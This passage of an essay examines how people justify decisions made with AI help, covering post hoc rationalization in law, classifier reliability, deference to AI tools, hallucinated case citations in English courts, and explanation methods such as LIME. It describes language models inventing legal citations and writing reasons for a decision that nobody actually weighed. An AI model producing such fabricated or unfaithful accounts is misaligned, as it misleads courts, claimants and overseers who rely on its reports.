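The most encouraging evidence comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people in total. In the main studies, participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed in nine respects, such as size and kitchen quality, and then reported how much weight they had given to each. The researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the reported weights rose and fell exactly in line with the estimated ones.) Participants also described their weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their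 choices, which suggests that they weren't just guessing from their own behaviour. They were less accurate about how they had combined the weights into a decision.

The task probably explains much of the difference from the stocking study. The participants knew which nine features they were comparing, and nobody tested whether they also preferred the home on the right. People seem fairly good at saying how much weight they gave to considerations they were aware of, but bad at detecting influences they weren't looking for.

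An employer could check a recruiter's stated reasons in the same way. If she says that experience matters most to her, her last hundred decisions should show it. Real applicants differ in messier ways than hypothetical homes do, so the result would be less clear, but it would be better than relying on her word alone.

### Whether human decisions are just as opaque

Some philosophers apply this research to AI. Zerilli and co-authors argued in 2019 that people are often mistaken about their motivations and invent rationalizations afterwards, yet we accept the reasons they give. They concluded that demanding a complete and accurate account of how an AI system reached its output would be a double standard, and that a plausible explanation should be enough, even one that a separate program constructed after the event. Cameron Buckner makes a similar argument and cites the choice-blindness experiments.

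Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the "equal opacity argument". He points out that it moves from the claim that people are often wrong about their reasons to the claim that human decisions are never more transparent than those of AI systems. The research could support only the first claim. It is also doubtful that we simply accept people's reasons. We cross-examine witnesses and let people appeal decisions. Peters mentions Jocelyn Maclure's reply that such institutional checks apply to human decisions and can make up for individual failings.

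Peters's main reply is that giving a reason changes what a person does next. If a recruiter says she rejected a candidate for lack of relevant experience and then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. She knows this, so she has a motive to act in line with the reason she gave. Peters thinks that stating a reason often makes a commitment as well as describing the speaker's mind, and that the commitment can make the reason true of her later decisions.

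The choice-blindness research gives him some support. A follow-up, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), investigated whether the swaps affected later choices. Peters reports that in such studies, people who chose again between the same faces kept picking the one they had given reasons for, not the one they had originally preferred. He also describes an experiment in which Strandberg and co-authors misled people about their own ratings of a political statement. The resulting change of attitude was still there a week later, especially among those who had justified the opinion they thought was theirs.

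An explanation program has no such effect on the system it explains. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending using ethnicity, and a second program that explains its outputs by age because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation is false and will stay false until a programmer notices. (Language models that write a rationale for their own output raise further questions.)

This is a good reply to the claim that people and systems are equally opaque, but it does very little to remedy a false account of something a person has already done. Peters himself says that people can't change the past. Suppose the benefits officer tells the claimant that she refused him because of his savings, and from then on she checks everybody's savings. Later claimants are better off, and her reason is true of their refusals, but it is still not why she refused the first claimant.

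People can also commit themselves to a bad reason. A recruiter who rejects someone because of his accent, and explains that he had "poor communication skills", may go on applying that standard consistently to everybody with an accent. Peters is perhaps too confident when he infers that people know their reasons fairly well from how rarely others accuse them of inconsistency. A rejected applicant usually sees only one decision and has nothing to compare it with.

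Even if the equal opacity argument succeeded, it would only affect what we should expect of AI systems. It would not lower the standard for the people who use them. An officer who is unsure why she trusted an opaque system has to find out both her own reasons and how the system produced its output.

### The legal rule about reasons given later

When government decisions are challenged in court, officials sometimes defend them with better reasons that they thought of only after being sued. In the United States, the main rule on this comes from the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp*. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit on equal terms from shares they had bought during a reorganisation. It based its order on principles of fairness that judges had established, but the Court held that those principles didn't support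 the order. The Court said it was immaterial that the Commission might have made findings of its own to justify the order, because the Commission hadn't made them.

The Supreme Court held that an order must be judged on the grounds on which the agency acted, though it didn't require the agency to state them in any particular form or with elegance. The Court sent the case back to the Commission, which reached the same result with a new rationale, and in 1947 the Court upheld that decision. The rule therefore allows an agency to use better reasons later, provided that it makes a new decision based on them.

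The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020) applied this to the Trump administration's attempt to end a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the country as children. The acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended it with a brief memorandum, and nine months later her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote another defending the decision. The Court said that Nielsen could either explain the original reasoning more fully or make a new decision. She chose not to make a new decision, and most of her reasons bore little relation to Duke's, so the Court disregarded them as "post hoc rationalization".

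Chief Justice Roberts said the rule lets the public respond to the government's actual reasons in good time, gives people some confidence that those reasons aren't just convenient in court, and saves courts and litigants from having to deal with changing justifications. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed about how to apply the rule. According to the Federalist Society, he thought Nielsen's memorandum reasonably explained the decision and should have been enough.

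English courts have a similar rule. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a council refused to house a homeless family, then gave a different reason in court from the one in its letter. The Court of Appeal refused to accept the new reason. It said courts may accept later evidence that clarifies the original reasons or corrects a slip such as a missing word, but should be very cautious about evidence that contradicts them.

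Not every public decision has to meet this standard. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeal court can uphold a judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons. One explanation for the difference is that an appeal court can decide a question of law for itself, whereas a court that supplied an agency's missing reasons would be making a choice that Congress left to the agency. This also explains why courts may decline to send a case back when the agency could only have reached one result.

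The benefits case shows why that matters. If the claimant clearly had £18,400 and the officer had no discretion, the decision wasn't bad, and her rationalization hides only her bad conduct. But if a question remained, such as whether all the money was really his, nobody had considered it, and a good argument for refusing him can't show whether an honest review would have reached the same result.

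The rule is a less exact guide to private morality because it concerns the grounds an agency put on record, and courts are usually reluctant to investigate what an official was thinking. An adopter who checked the classifier's test results but told nobody can still tell her family later, and they should believe her if they have reason to. A person can also record a false reason when she acts. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent back the government's decision to ask about citizenship in the census because the official reason seemed contrived, even though the government had given it at the time.

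### Letting a language model write the reasons

Suppose the officer gives a language model the claimant's file and the word "refused", and asks for a letter. It replies:

"Your savings on 3 March were £18,400, which is above the £16,000 limit. We considered your statement that £5,000 of your savings belonged to your sister, but we were not satisfied that it did."

The first two sentences are true regardless of who made the decision or how. The other two describe something as having been considered, but nobody considered it if the officer never opened the file. These two sentences also matter most to the claimant, because without his sister's money he had £13,400, which was under the limit.

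The model can write all of this because it can identify plausible reasons for refusing such a claim. It is in much the same position as the students who had never read the passage about the crib. The reasons it gives may well be good ones, but they are the officer's reasons only if she has told it what hers were or if its answer happens to match them.

The model could still help her give an honest account. If she noted "over the limit, no documents from sister" when she decided, and the model turns this into polite sentences, the reasons are hers. If she is willing to admit that she relied on the high-risk flag and didn't read the file, the model can write a clear letter saying that too.

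Asking her to check the draft for anything she didn't consider is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In the card-trick experiment, many people defended a choice they hadn't made without objecting. None of the experiments described above tested reasons written by a machine, so it is a conjecture that she would come to regard the model's reasons as her own. But it would be sensible for her to write down her reasons in a line or two before seeing the draft, and then delete anything in it that goes beyond them.

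In a November 2025 opinion about immigration enforcement in Chicago, the federal judge Sara Ellis noted that body-camera footage showed an agent giving ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, and asking it to write a narrative for a report. She wrote that using ChatGPT for reports on the use of force further undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why the reports were inaccurate. Such a report is supposed to record what the agent saw and why he thought force was necessary, but a model given only a sentence and a few images has to fill in most of that itself.

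Language models also weaken the legal rule's protection, because officials no longer have to think up the reasons they sign. The date on a letter may show only that the text existed before anyone complained. Notes, drafts and a record of which documents an official opened would be better evidence of their reasoning.

An officer who finds she has signed such a letter can decide again, as the Commission did in the 1947 case. She would have to read the file, ask the sister about the £5,000, and be willing to pay the claimant if the answer is convincing. Her new reasons would then be the ones she acted on, even if she refuses him a second time. She should also tell him that there were two decisions, since the first may have left him without help with his rent for several weeks.

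## When an AI output is a good reason to act

The benefits officer can consult a file when deciding again, but the adopter in Babushkina's example has no file and can't see the animal, so she can reason only from the classifier's output. Babushkina sets out three versions of the decision, which differ in how much they help the adopter.

### From the animal to the output

Under the first version, she should adopt the animal if it is a dog. Her decision will succeed or fail by that standard, but she can't apply it, just as an investor can't apply the advice to buy only shares that are going to rise. Under the second, her reason depends on whether she is right about the animal. That doesn't help her much more, because a false belief feels the same as a true one to the person who holds it.

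In the third version, the question is whether the output is a good reason to believe that the animal is a dog, and she can investigate that. In the first version, if the answer was no, the animal was a wolf, and she knew what to do about a wolf. Now a no leaves open which animal it is, so she has to find out more or knowingly take a risk. A form that offers only "accept" and "reject" doesn't allow for this.

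The third version is also about one output and one animal, so the classifier's "high success rate" is relevant only if her photograph resembles the test photographs in whatever ways affect the output.

If the adopter replied that she had complete confidence in the system, she would only be describing her state of mind, whereas Babushkina wants a reason that would hold for anyone in the adopter's position. If her more suspicious sister had received the same output, she would have felt less confident, but the evidence would have been exactly as good. Confidence can count for something when it has a record behind it, as with a shepherd who has been telling dogs from wolves for forty years, but then it is the record that supports the belief.

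The percentage on the screen has a similar weakness because it comes from the same process as the word "dog". If the background misleads the system, it may label a wolf "dog" and still show a high percentage.

### The same output with and without snow

The background of a photograph can make a large difference to how often the system mistakes a wolf for a dog. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system is shown 500 dogs and 500 wolves, and it labels 95% of the dogs "dog". It also labels 5% of the wolves "dog" if they stand in snow, and 60% if they don't.

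| | Wolves in snow | Wolves without snow |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs labelled "dog" | 475 of 500 | 475 of 500 |
| Wolves labelled "dog" | 25 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Total labelled "dog" | 500 | 775 |
| Share of these that are dogs | 475 ÷ 500 = 95% | 475 ÷ 775 = about 61% |

Before the adopter sees any output, the chance that her animal is a dog is 50%. The output "dog" raises it to 95% in the first column but only to about 61% in the second, where nearly two in five of the animals labelled "dog" are wolves.

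She wouldn't discover this by asking how accurate the system is. If the company tested it on wolves in snow, it was right about 475 dogs and 475 wolves, so the company can honestly answer "95%". Without snow, it is right about 475 dogs and only 200 wolves, or 67.5%. Testing it on more dogs wouldn't help, since it does equally well on dogs in both columns.

She needs to ask how often the system labels a wolf "dog" in photographs like hers. She has never heard about the snow, so she doesn't know which similarities matter. But she can ask where the test photographs came from, and whoever took her photograph can compare it with them. It would be even better to ask somebody to try the system on 20 known wolves photographed in the same place and season. At an error rate of 5% it would mislabel about one of them, and at 60% about twelve, a difference people can notice without understanding the network.

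She should also ask how common wolves are among the animals she might be offered. If nine in ten were wolves, even the better error rate would leave only a 68% chance that an animal labelled "dog" was one. If only one in a hundred were a wolf, the chance would be over 99% even at the worse rate, but it would already have been 99% before she used the system. In that case her best answer to her family would be that wolves are rare there, and she wouldn't need to mention the classifier.

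### Whether a correct belief is just luck

Babushkina makes two stronger claims about AI outputs in general. The first is that a belief based on one isn't knowledge, because when it is correct, that is largely luck. She compares relying on such outputs to asking a random person on the street or flipping a coin, which can give some reason to believe something, but not reliably. The second is that a responsible person should never use AI for a decision "without additional truth-validating methods".

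The first claim is reasonable in the case of the adopter whose photograph has no snow in it. If her animal is a dog, her belief is true, but the system would also have called most wolves dogs. The claim is much less plausible for a tool that would have called only one wolf in twenty a dog.

Babushkina argues that nothing guarantees a correct output in a new case. But hardly anything outside logic and mathematics comes with such a guarantee. A vet, for example, can mistake a wolf hybrid for a husky. Babushkina allows that some methods leave a degree of uncertainty, but says we can normally state the conditions under which they guarantee that we aren't mistaken. This standard is sensible if it requires high reliability under known conditions instead of a guarantee, and a well-tested AI tool could meet it. The adopter's classifier fails this standard because nobody has told her that it depends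 on snow.

She also argues that AI doesn't aim at truth. A neural network measures how well a new image fits a pattern extracted from other images, so when it outputs "dog", the word refers to a property of the image and not to a kind of animal. But a thermometer doesn't aim at truth either. Its liquid expands, and people have established that this expansion follows the temperature closely enough to be useful. The argument does show that somebody has to establish a similar connection between the network's patterns and actual dogs, which can seem unnecessary because the output is an English word.

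The adopter can also be lucky that she used the tool where it happened to work. Suppose her photograph was taken in the snow, so the system is reliable for it, but she has no idea that the snow matters. Some philosophers, called reliabilists, would say that her belief is justified because a reliable process produced it. But her family wants to know what grounds *she* had, and she can't cite the match between her photograph and the test photographs, because she didn't know about it.

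### Relying on a tested tool

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of reliabilism for medical AI. They argue that doctors are justified in believing a system's results if its algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow how it works. Doctors already use MRI scanners without being able to fully explain how they work, and we still hold doctors responsible for how they use the scanners.

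Durán and Jongsma describe four kinds of evidence for a system's reliability, so doctors don't have to take it on trust. Developers can compare the system's results with known solutions and experimental data. They can also do a robustness analysis, which looks for results that are artefacts of the model. The system may have a history of successful or unsuccessful use, and experts can judge the system. For the adopter's classifier, a robustness analysis might involve replacing the snow behind the wolves with a lawn and running the system again, which would probably expose the flaw in an afternoon.

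The evidence that an AI tool is reliable also has to come from the setting where it is used. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A Danish doctor who cited only its record in New York would not have a good reason to rely on it in Copenhagen.

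However, being right "most of the time" is a low standard. The invented classifier meets it by being right about 67.5% of animals without snow. Whether that is good enough depends on what the user will do with the output. It would be fine for sorting holiday photographs. For choosing a pet, even 95% would be worrying, because one in twenty people who acted on the word "dog" would take home a wolf.

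Durán and Jongsma hold that a justified belief in a system's result doesn't justify acting on it. Their example is an algorithm that detects an increased risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, because the infection can be fatal. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can accept the prediction and say they are putting safety first. A doctor whose only reason for giving the drug is that the algorithm is reliable hasn't explained why she chose to treat the baby rather than wait.

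Babushkina's second claim could mean either that someone must test the tool or that someone must confirm each output. She seems to mean that the adopter must confirm the output, since she says the adopter should seek other confirmation that the animal is a dog or accept that they are taking a risk. Requiring confirmation of every output is too strict as a rule for all AI tools. We don't ask doctors to confirm every MRI scan by surgery, and an independent check may be less accurate than the tool.

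But the advice is right for the adopter, even if her tool is well tested. Somebody could go and look at the animal in ten minutes, and a 5% chance of a wolf in the house easily justifies that. She would have the same reason to send somebody if a stranger had told her over the phone that the animal was a dog.

### When the tool's answer can replace one's own

A doctor who uses a well-tested tool will sometimes disagree with it, and then she has to decide how much her own opinion should count. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of a pre-emptive reason applies here. A pre-emptive reason replaces other reasons instead of being weighed along with them. For example, two neighbours might take a dispute about a fence to an arbitrator, who bases her ruling on the considerations they have put to her. If they then treat the ruling as just one more consideration and weigh everything again, there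 was no point in going to her.

Other philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, have applied this idea to belief. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls its application to AI tools "AI Preemptionism". On this view, a user should replace her own reasons with a tool's output when the tool is a recognised authority on the question. According to Lange, the main argument for this view is based on track records. If the tool is more reliable than the user, any compromise between its answer and hers will tend to be less accurate than its answer alone.

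Suppose a tool is right about whether patients need a certain drug in 95 cases out of 100, and a doctor working alone is right in 80. She will be right 95 times if she always follows the tool, and 80 times if she overrules it whenever they disagree. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she will be right 87.5 times on average. Giving the two judgments equal weight therefore means that several more patients get the wrong treatment than if she had always followed the tool.

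She could do better than 95 if she overruled the tool only when she knew something important that it didn't take into account. For example, a patient may have told her about an allergy that isn't in his records. If she had replaced her own reasons with the output, she would ignore the allergy.

Lange rejects AI Preemptionism partly for this reason. He worries that people will assume a system with an impressive record has already considered everything they know. They may also miss its mistakes, because it doesn't hesitate or express doubt as a human expert might. And if the system gives no reasons for its output, a doctor who discards her own reasons has none left to consider.

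Lange defends what he calls a total evidence view. The user gives the output a lot of weight but keeps her own reasons. In practice, she follows a recognised authority by default, and withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which people have validated the tool.
- There is evidence that the tool is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
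- The user has reasons of her own that the tool plausibly didn't consider.

This is closer to pre-emption than its name suggests. If none of the four exceptions applies, the doctor should defer, so a vague feeling that the patient doesn't need the drug should make no difference. That seems right, given her record. But she has to keep thinking about the patient, or she won't notice when an exception applies.

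The adopter can't easily use Lange's rule, because she has no way of knowing that a photograph without snow falls under the first exception. Lange accepts that users need some means of detecting such problems, and he thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities. He says some narrow medical imaging systems come close, because they have been through rigorous clinical validation and let doctors question odd results.

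Lange has kept to this position since. In an article in press at the *American Journal of Bioethics*, he argues that pre-emptive deference to conversational AI is especially objectionable in psychotherapy, because it undermines the self-knowledge and critical reflection that therapy is meant to develop (Lange, 2026). He leaves open whether people can keep their deference at the right level over many conversations, since they tend to treat the system as if it were human.

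The argument from track records is also limited because it only compares the tool with its user. The adopter can't see the animal, so she would be right half the time if she guessed. The classifier is right about two-thirds of the time when there is no snow, so if she had to bet, she should bet on its answer. But she doesn't have to bet, because the third version of her decision allows her to say that she doesn't know yet.

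A user can therefore let an output replace her own view of the facts if she has good evidence that the tool is better than she is at cases like this one, sees no sign that this case is an exception, and can't easily find out more. If somebody later asks for her reasons, she can give these. She doesn't have to explain how the tool reached its output, but she has to show that its record was relevant and that she looked for exceptions. She still has to decide what to do about the facts, as the doctors treating the premature baby did.

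### Lawyers who cited cases that didn't exist

English judges have had to decide what duties a professional has when she relies on a tool known to be unreliable. The leading judgment is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together.

In the first, a barrister representing a homeless man cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied using AI for her research, and the court didn't establish where the cases came from. It said that either she had included fake citations deliberately, or she had used generative AI and her denial was untruthful.

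In the second case, a businessman was claiming £89.4 million from a bank and its affiliate. A schedule of the authorities put before the court listed 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that didn't exist. The businessman explained that he had generated the citations with publicly available AI tools, legal search engines and online sources. He had complete confidence in them. His solicitor had used his research without checking it. One of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the case.

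The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official databases of legislation and judgments, before using them to advise a client or argue in court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on research that somebody else did with AI, just as they are responsible for checking the work of a trainee.

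Reliance was no excuse here. Professional bodies had been warning about invented cases since 2023, and anyone can search the National Archives' collection of judgments online. The judge also needs to be able to rely on the lawyers. In the businessman's case, he trusted his sources, the solicitor trusted him, and the judge was supposed to trust the solicitor, so each could point to someone else even though nobody had read the cases.

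Reliance did excuse one person, a paralegal at the law centre representing the homeless man. She had passed the council's complaints on to the barrister and to her supervising solicitor, and had followed the solicitor's instructions. The court found that she wasn't at fault in any way, but it criticised the solicitor. He had seen a letter from the council stating that the cases didn't exist, but responded inadequately. Until then, he might have had some reason to trust the barrister's citations, but the letter should have made him reconsider.

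The barrister argued that the legal principles she had cited the cases for were sound and that other cases supported them. Her side compared the citations to the wrong label on a tin that contains the right product. The court replied that this entirely missed the point. A citation lets the judge and the other side check an argument, which they can't do if the case doesn't exist. She had also misstated the law. She wrote that it *requires* a council to house someone while it reviews its decision about him, but the statute says that the council *may*.

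A tax tribunal had suggested that people could reduce the danger by, among other things, telling an AI tool not to answer if it was unsure. The High Court doubted that this would make much difference, and said that the critical safeguard was to check the output against an authoritative source. It described a 2023 American case, *Mata v Avianca*, in which a judge ordered a lawyer to produce the cases he had cited. The lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise them and handed in the result, so he was relying on the same tool again instead of checking its output independently.

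In legal research, Babushkina's demand that somebody validate each output is reasonable. Checking a citation takes little time, and even a much better tool wouldn't make it unnecessary. If a tool invented only one citation in a hundred, and its errors were independent of each other, a document with 45 citations would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one fake. Lee, in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, describes what a lawyer has to check: that the authority exists, and that she has described it accurately. Once she has read the case, she can cite it because of what is in it, and it doesn't matter that a chatbot led her to it.

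Courts expect less of people without lawyers. In a 2023 tax appeal, a woman relied on nine decisions that turned out to be invented, and the tribunal accepted that she hadn't known. She reasonably asked how it could be sure that the tax authority's cases were genuine. The tribunal answered that the authority had supplied the full judgments, which were also available on public websites she hadn't heard of. But Blomfield concludes in *Synthetic Counsel and the Hallucination Defence* that lawyers can't excuse a failure to check by pleading ignorance of a tool's limitations.

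Later decisions have followed this approach. According to Mondaq's *AI In The Courtroom*, a tribunal in *Elden v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2026) responded to inaccurate AI-generated case summaries by setting conditions for the next written argument. The argument had to quote directly from the judgments, with the full text attached, and include a signed statement that somebody had checked every case summary and reference. Anyone who signs such a statement falsely can't later claim that the question of checking never came up.

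In *Cork v Smith* (2026), a judge asked the law firm Pinsent Masons what power he had to release a liquidator from liability. Mondaq's *A Message To (Young) Lawyers* reports that the firm quoted a rule as giving him that power, but he looked it up and found that it didn't. A young lawyer had relied on AI. When the judge wrote again, the firm told him that the wording it had presented as a quotation was a summary conclusion drawn from several other rules, and he was "astonished".

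Some AI output can't be checked against a database. According to *Inteligența artificială a inventat legi și declarații folosite în instanță*, a Romanian news report, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 court cases affected by improper use of AI in England and Wales in 2026. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's account of a serious assault and asked for a document emotional enough to make the judge cry. Only the victim can say with authority how the assault affected her. The officer could have compared the draft with the transcript, but he would have had to ask her about anything that went beyond it.

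## Whether explanations of AI outputs help users evaluate them

A manager whose software ranks ten job applicants can't check the ranking by looking up who will do the job best, as a lawyer can check a citation by looking up the case. He has to judge it in some other way. If a colleague had ranked the applicants, he would ask for her reasons. Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith argued in 2022 that systems that recommend decisions should give reasons too, because otherwise the person who makes the final decision often can't be morally responsible for it.

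### Herbert and April

Their example is Herbert, a human resources manager whose company uses a system to rank applicants but leaves the decision to him. One applicant, April, is a Black woman. In the first version, the system ranks her low because it is biased against Black women. A trustworthy body has accredited the system, so Herbert justifiably believes it is unbiased, and he rejects April on its recommendation.

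Herbert rejects April and, in the same act, discriminates against her. He knows that he is rejecting her, but he isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating. Baum and co-authors hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know it under the relevant descriptions. They conclude that Herbert isn't responsible, in the sense of blameworthy, for the discrimination. He is still answerable, because April can ask him why he rejected her, but he has very little to tell her.

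An explanation might have helped him. If it had shown that the ranking depended on April's race, he would have known what he was about to do. If it had shown only that her university, hobbies and postcode mattered a lot, he might have noticed that the university was historically Black and compared her ranking with those of similar applicants who had studied elsewhere.

In the second version, Herbert has read the applications himself and put April among the best three. She has more relevant experience than most of the others, has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. He knows these reasons aren't conclusive. The system puts her in the top ten but not the top three. It may have a bug or a bias, or it may have detected that people with her particular combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which. Baum and co-authors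 say that he therefore can't reasonably resolve the disagreement and his decision will be arbitrary whether he keeps her or drops her. He may wrong April by following the system or harm his company by overruling it.

They argue that keeping a human in the decision creates a dilemma. When Herbert and the system agree, having both is, in their view, pointless. When the two disagree and Herbert's own reasons aren't conclusive, the unexplained recommendation deprives him of the knowledge he needs to be responsible for the result, even though he was involved so that he could be responsible for it.

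Agreement between Herbert and the system seems more useful than that. Suppose Herbert is right about whether an applicant belongs on the shortlist 80% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right in 72% of cases and both be wrong in 2%, so when they agree, they are right about 97% of the time. In those cases Herbert makes the same decision he would have made alone, but on better grounds, and he can spend the time he saves on the 26% of applicants they disagree about.

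"Arbitrary" is also too strong if Herbert has those figures. When they disagree, the system is right 18 times out of 26, which gives him some reason to follow it without knowing how it works. But this is an average over all applicants, and it is of very little use to him if the system's mistakes are concentrated among Black women. Baum and co-authors point out that such biases are hard to test for, because developers often have no data on the relevant characteristics. Their argument is most convincing when Herbert suspects a fault that would not show in the overall record.

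### Disagreements of fact and of relation

To resolve a disagreement with the system, Herbert has to find out what it is about. Baum and co-authors call it a disagreement of fact if he and the system represent the world differently. For example, he may believe that April has more experience than the other applicants, while she has less in the system's data. In that case, he can look at her CV again.

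Herbert and the system have a disagreement of relation if they start from the same facts about April but treat them differently. The system may give more weight to her grades than Herbert does, or may treat several strengths together as a sign that she will leave. Baum and co-authors also imagine a case where both have the information that April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system no longer counts Yale in April's favour, and it counts the bribe against her as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert, who in this version has rather low moral standards, also stops counting Yale, but he sees the bribe as a reason to hire April because he infers that her family is rich and well connected.

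On this view, an explanation should do more than list the facts that mattered. It should show which facts counted for and against April, how strongly, and which ones only cancelled or weakened others. With that information, Herbert may decide that integrity matters more than connections, or he may overrule the system because it gives no weight to connections. Either way, he will understand what he is deciding, and April can blame him if he decides badly.

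### Whether a system has reasons

Baum and co-authors say that AI systems, like people, have motivating reasons, though they use the term more loosely for AI systems. On their functional view, information can be one of a system's motivating reasons if it plays a certain role in determining the output, even if the system isn't aware of anything. They want explanations to give these reasons rather than normative ones because the system may be wrong, and when it is, Herbert needs to see what it relied on.

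Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues for the claim in the title on both main families of theories of reason explanation. On the first, which includes Davidson's theory, a reason explanation cites the agent's causal or dispositional states. But somebody who acts for a reason also takes something to count in favour of what she does, and it is unclear which states of an opaque network could amount to that normative attitude. On the second, a reason explanation interprets the decision so that it looks good from the decision-maker's perspective. That assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and the person giving the explanation should be able to answer further questions about them.

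If a colleague told Herbert that April would probably leave soon, he could ask why that mattered, and the colleague might say that new staff take six months to train. A chart showing that "expected length of stay" lowered April's score doesn't include such an answer. Graff thinks we should regard these charts as causal explanations, and warns that if people call them reasons, users may expect too much of them and rely on them too heavily.

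Baum and co-authors could reply that they have already said they use the word loosely. But they defend reason explanations partly because people settle disagreements by exchanging reasons, and the comparison is weaker if the AI system can't defend any. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) presents a method that associates neurons with the propositions they support. The method counts as faithful because intervening on the network in line with these "reasons" changes its behaviour as expected. This is a useful causal test, but a network could pass it without having the attitudes Graff asks about.

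Herbert may not need the system to have reasons. Suppose he learns that people with April's profile usually leave within a year. He can check this against the company's staff records. If it is true, it counts somewhat against hiring her, whether or not it influenced the ranking. He could have learned the same thing from a colleague. Once he has checked it and decided how much it matters, it is his own reason, and he can give it to April if she asks.

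Herbert needs to know what influenced the ranking to decide whether to trust it. Suppose the screen shows the pattern about people leaving, but the ranking really depended on April's postcode. Even if the pattern were real, the explanation would mislead him by reassuring him about a biased system. Peters describes the same danger with a program that cites age to explain predictions based on ethnicity. Although a causal account of Herbert's own behaviour would be a poor answer to April, an accurate causal account of the system can give him grounds for relying on it or ignoring it.

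How much an explanation can acceptably be simplified depends on what the user needs it for. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends researchers who put interpretability ahead of completeness, and sometimes ahead of realism, so that users get an explanation they can follow even if it doesn't match how the network computed its output. That compromise is reasonable if Herbert only wants ideas to check for himself, but much riskier if he is looking for bias.

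### Two ways of explaining an output

LIME is a widely known method for explaining a single output, published by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016. For a classifier that labels photographs, it works roughly like this:

1. Divide the photograph into patches.
2. Make many copies of it, with different patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and record its score.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the score by adding up a weight for each visible patch. Copies that are more like the original count for more.
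5. Show the user the patches with the largest weights.

Suppose a photograph of a wolf in snow is divided into two patches, the animal and the snow, and a classifier gives it a score of 0.90 for "wolf". The score is 0.85 with the animal greyed out, 0.20 with the snow greyed out, and 0.15 with both greyed out. The formula "0.15, plus 0.70 if the snow is visible, plus 0.05 if the animal is visible" reproduces all four scores. It shows the user that the score depended almost entirely on the snow.

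The formula is called a local surrogate because it stands in for the network only for inputs close to this one. It could be quite wrong about a wolf on a beach. With real photographs, it is also only an approximation, since a network rarely behaves as neatly as it does here. The user must already know that snow is a bad guide to whether an animal is a wolf, because the formula doesn't show that.

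A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter and co-authors proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions. April might learn that the system would have recommended her with two more years of experience. This is easy to understand and could help her if she wants to apply again.

A counterfactual explanation is less useful for settling Herbert's disagreement with the system. Baum and co-authors imagine that he receives the explanation "If her mother had not bribed the school, the system would have recommended April." This doesn't tell him whether the bribe counted against April or only cancelled the advantage of having gone to Yale, and he agrees with only one of these.

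There can also be many true counterfactuals about the same output. Perhaps the system would have recommended April with two more years' experience, but would also have recommended her with a different postcode. If Herbert sees only the first, he won't suspect anything. He would do better to choose the change himself, for example by submitting her application again with the postcode of a richer area. If her ranking jumps, he has learned something that he can act on, and he didn't have to rely on anyone else's choice of what to show him. (If it doesn't jump, the bias may be working through her hobbies instead.)

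### Huskies in the snow

Babushkina's classifier, which recognises wolves by the snow, has a real predecessor that Ribeiro and co-authors deliberately built with the same fault to see whether LIME would help people notice it. They trained it on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that all the wolves had snow in the background and none of the huskies did.

They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labelled one husky in snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing LIME's explanations.

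| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large improvement, and it is what the adopter needed. But the conditions were favourable. The students knew about machine learning, and snow in the background is obviously irrelevant to whether an animal is a dog or a wolf. Almost half of them had thought of the snow before they saw any explanation. There was also no comparison group that spent longer looking at the same ten photographs without explanations. And the students were deciding whether to trust the classifier, whereas a doctor or manager who uses a system at work is usually deciding about a patient or an applicant, and may not be thinking about the system much.

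### Rationales written by language models

Unlike LIME, a language model can answer follow-up questions. If Herbert asks one why it matters that April may leave soon, it will probably write something sensible about the cost of training new staff. This looks like the kind of explanation Graff finds missing from other systems, but the model can write it regardless of what produced its assessment of April. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects what influenced the output.

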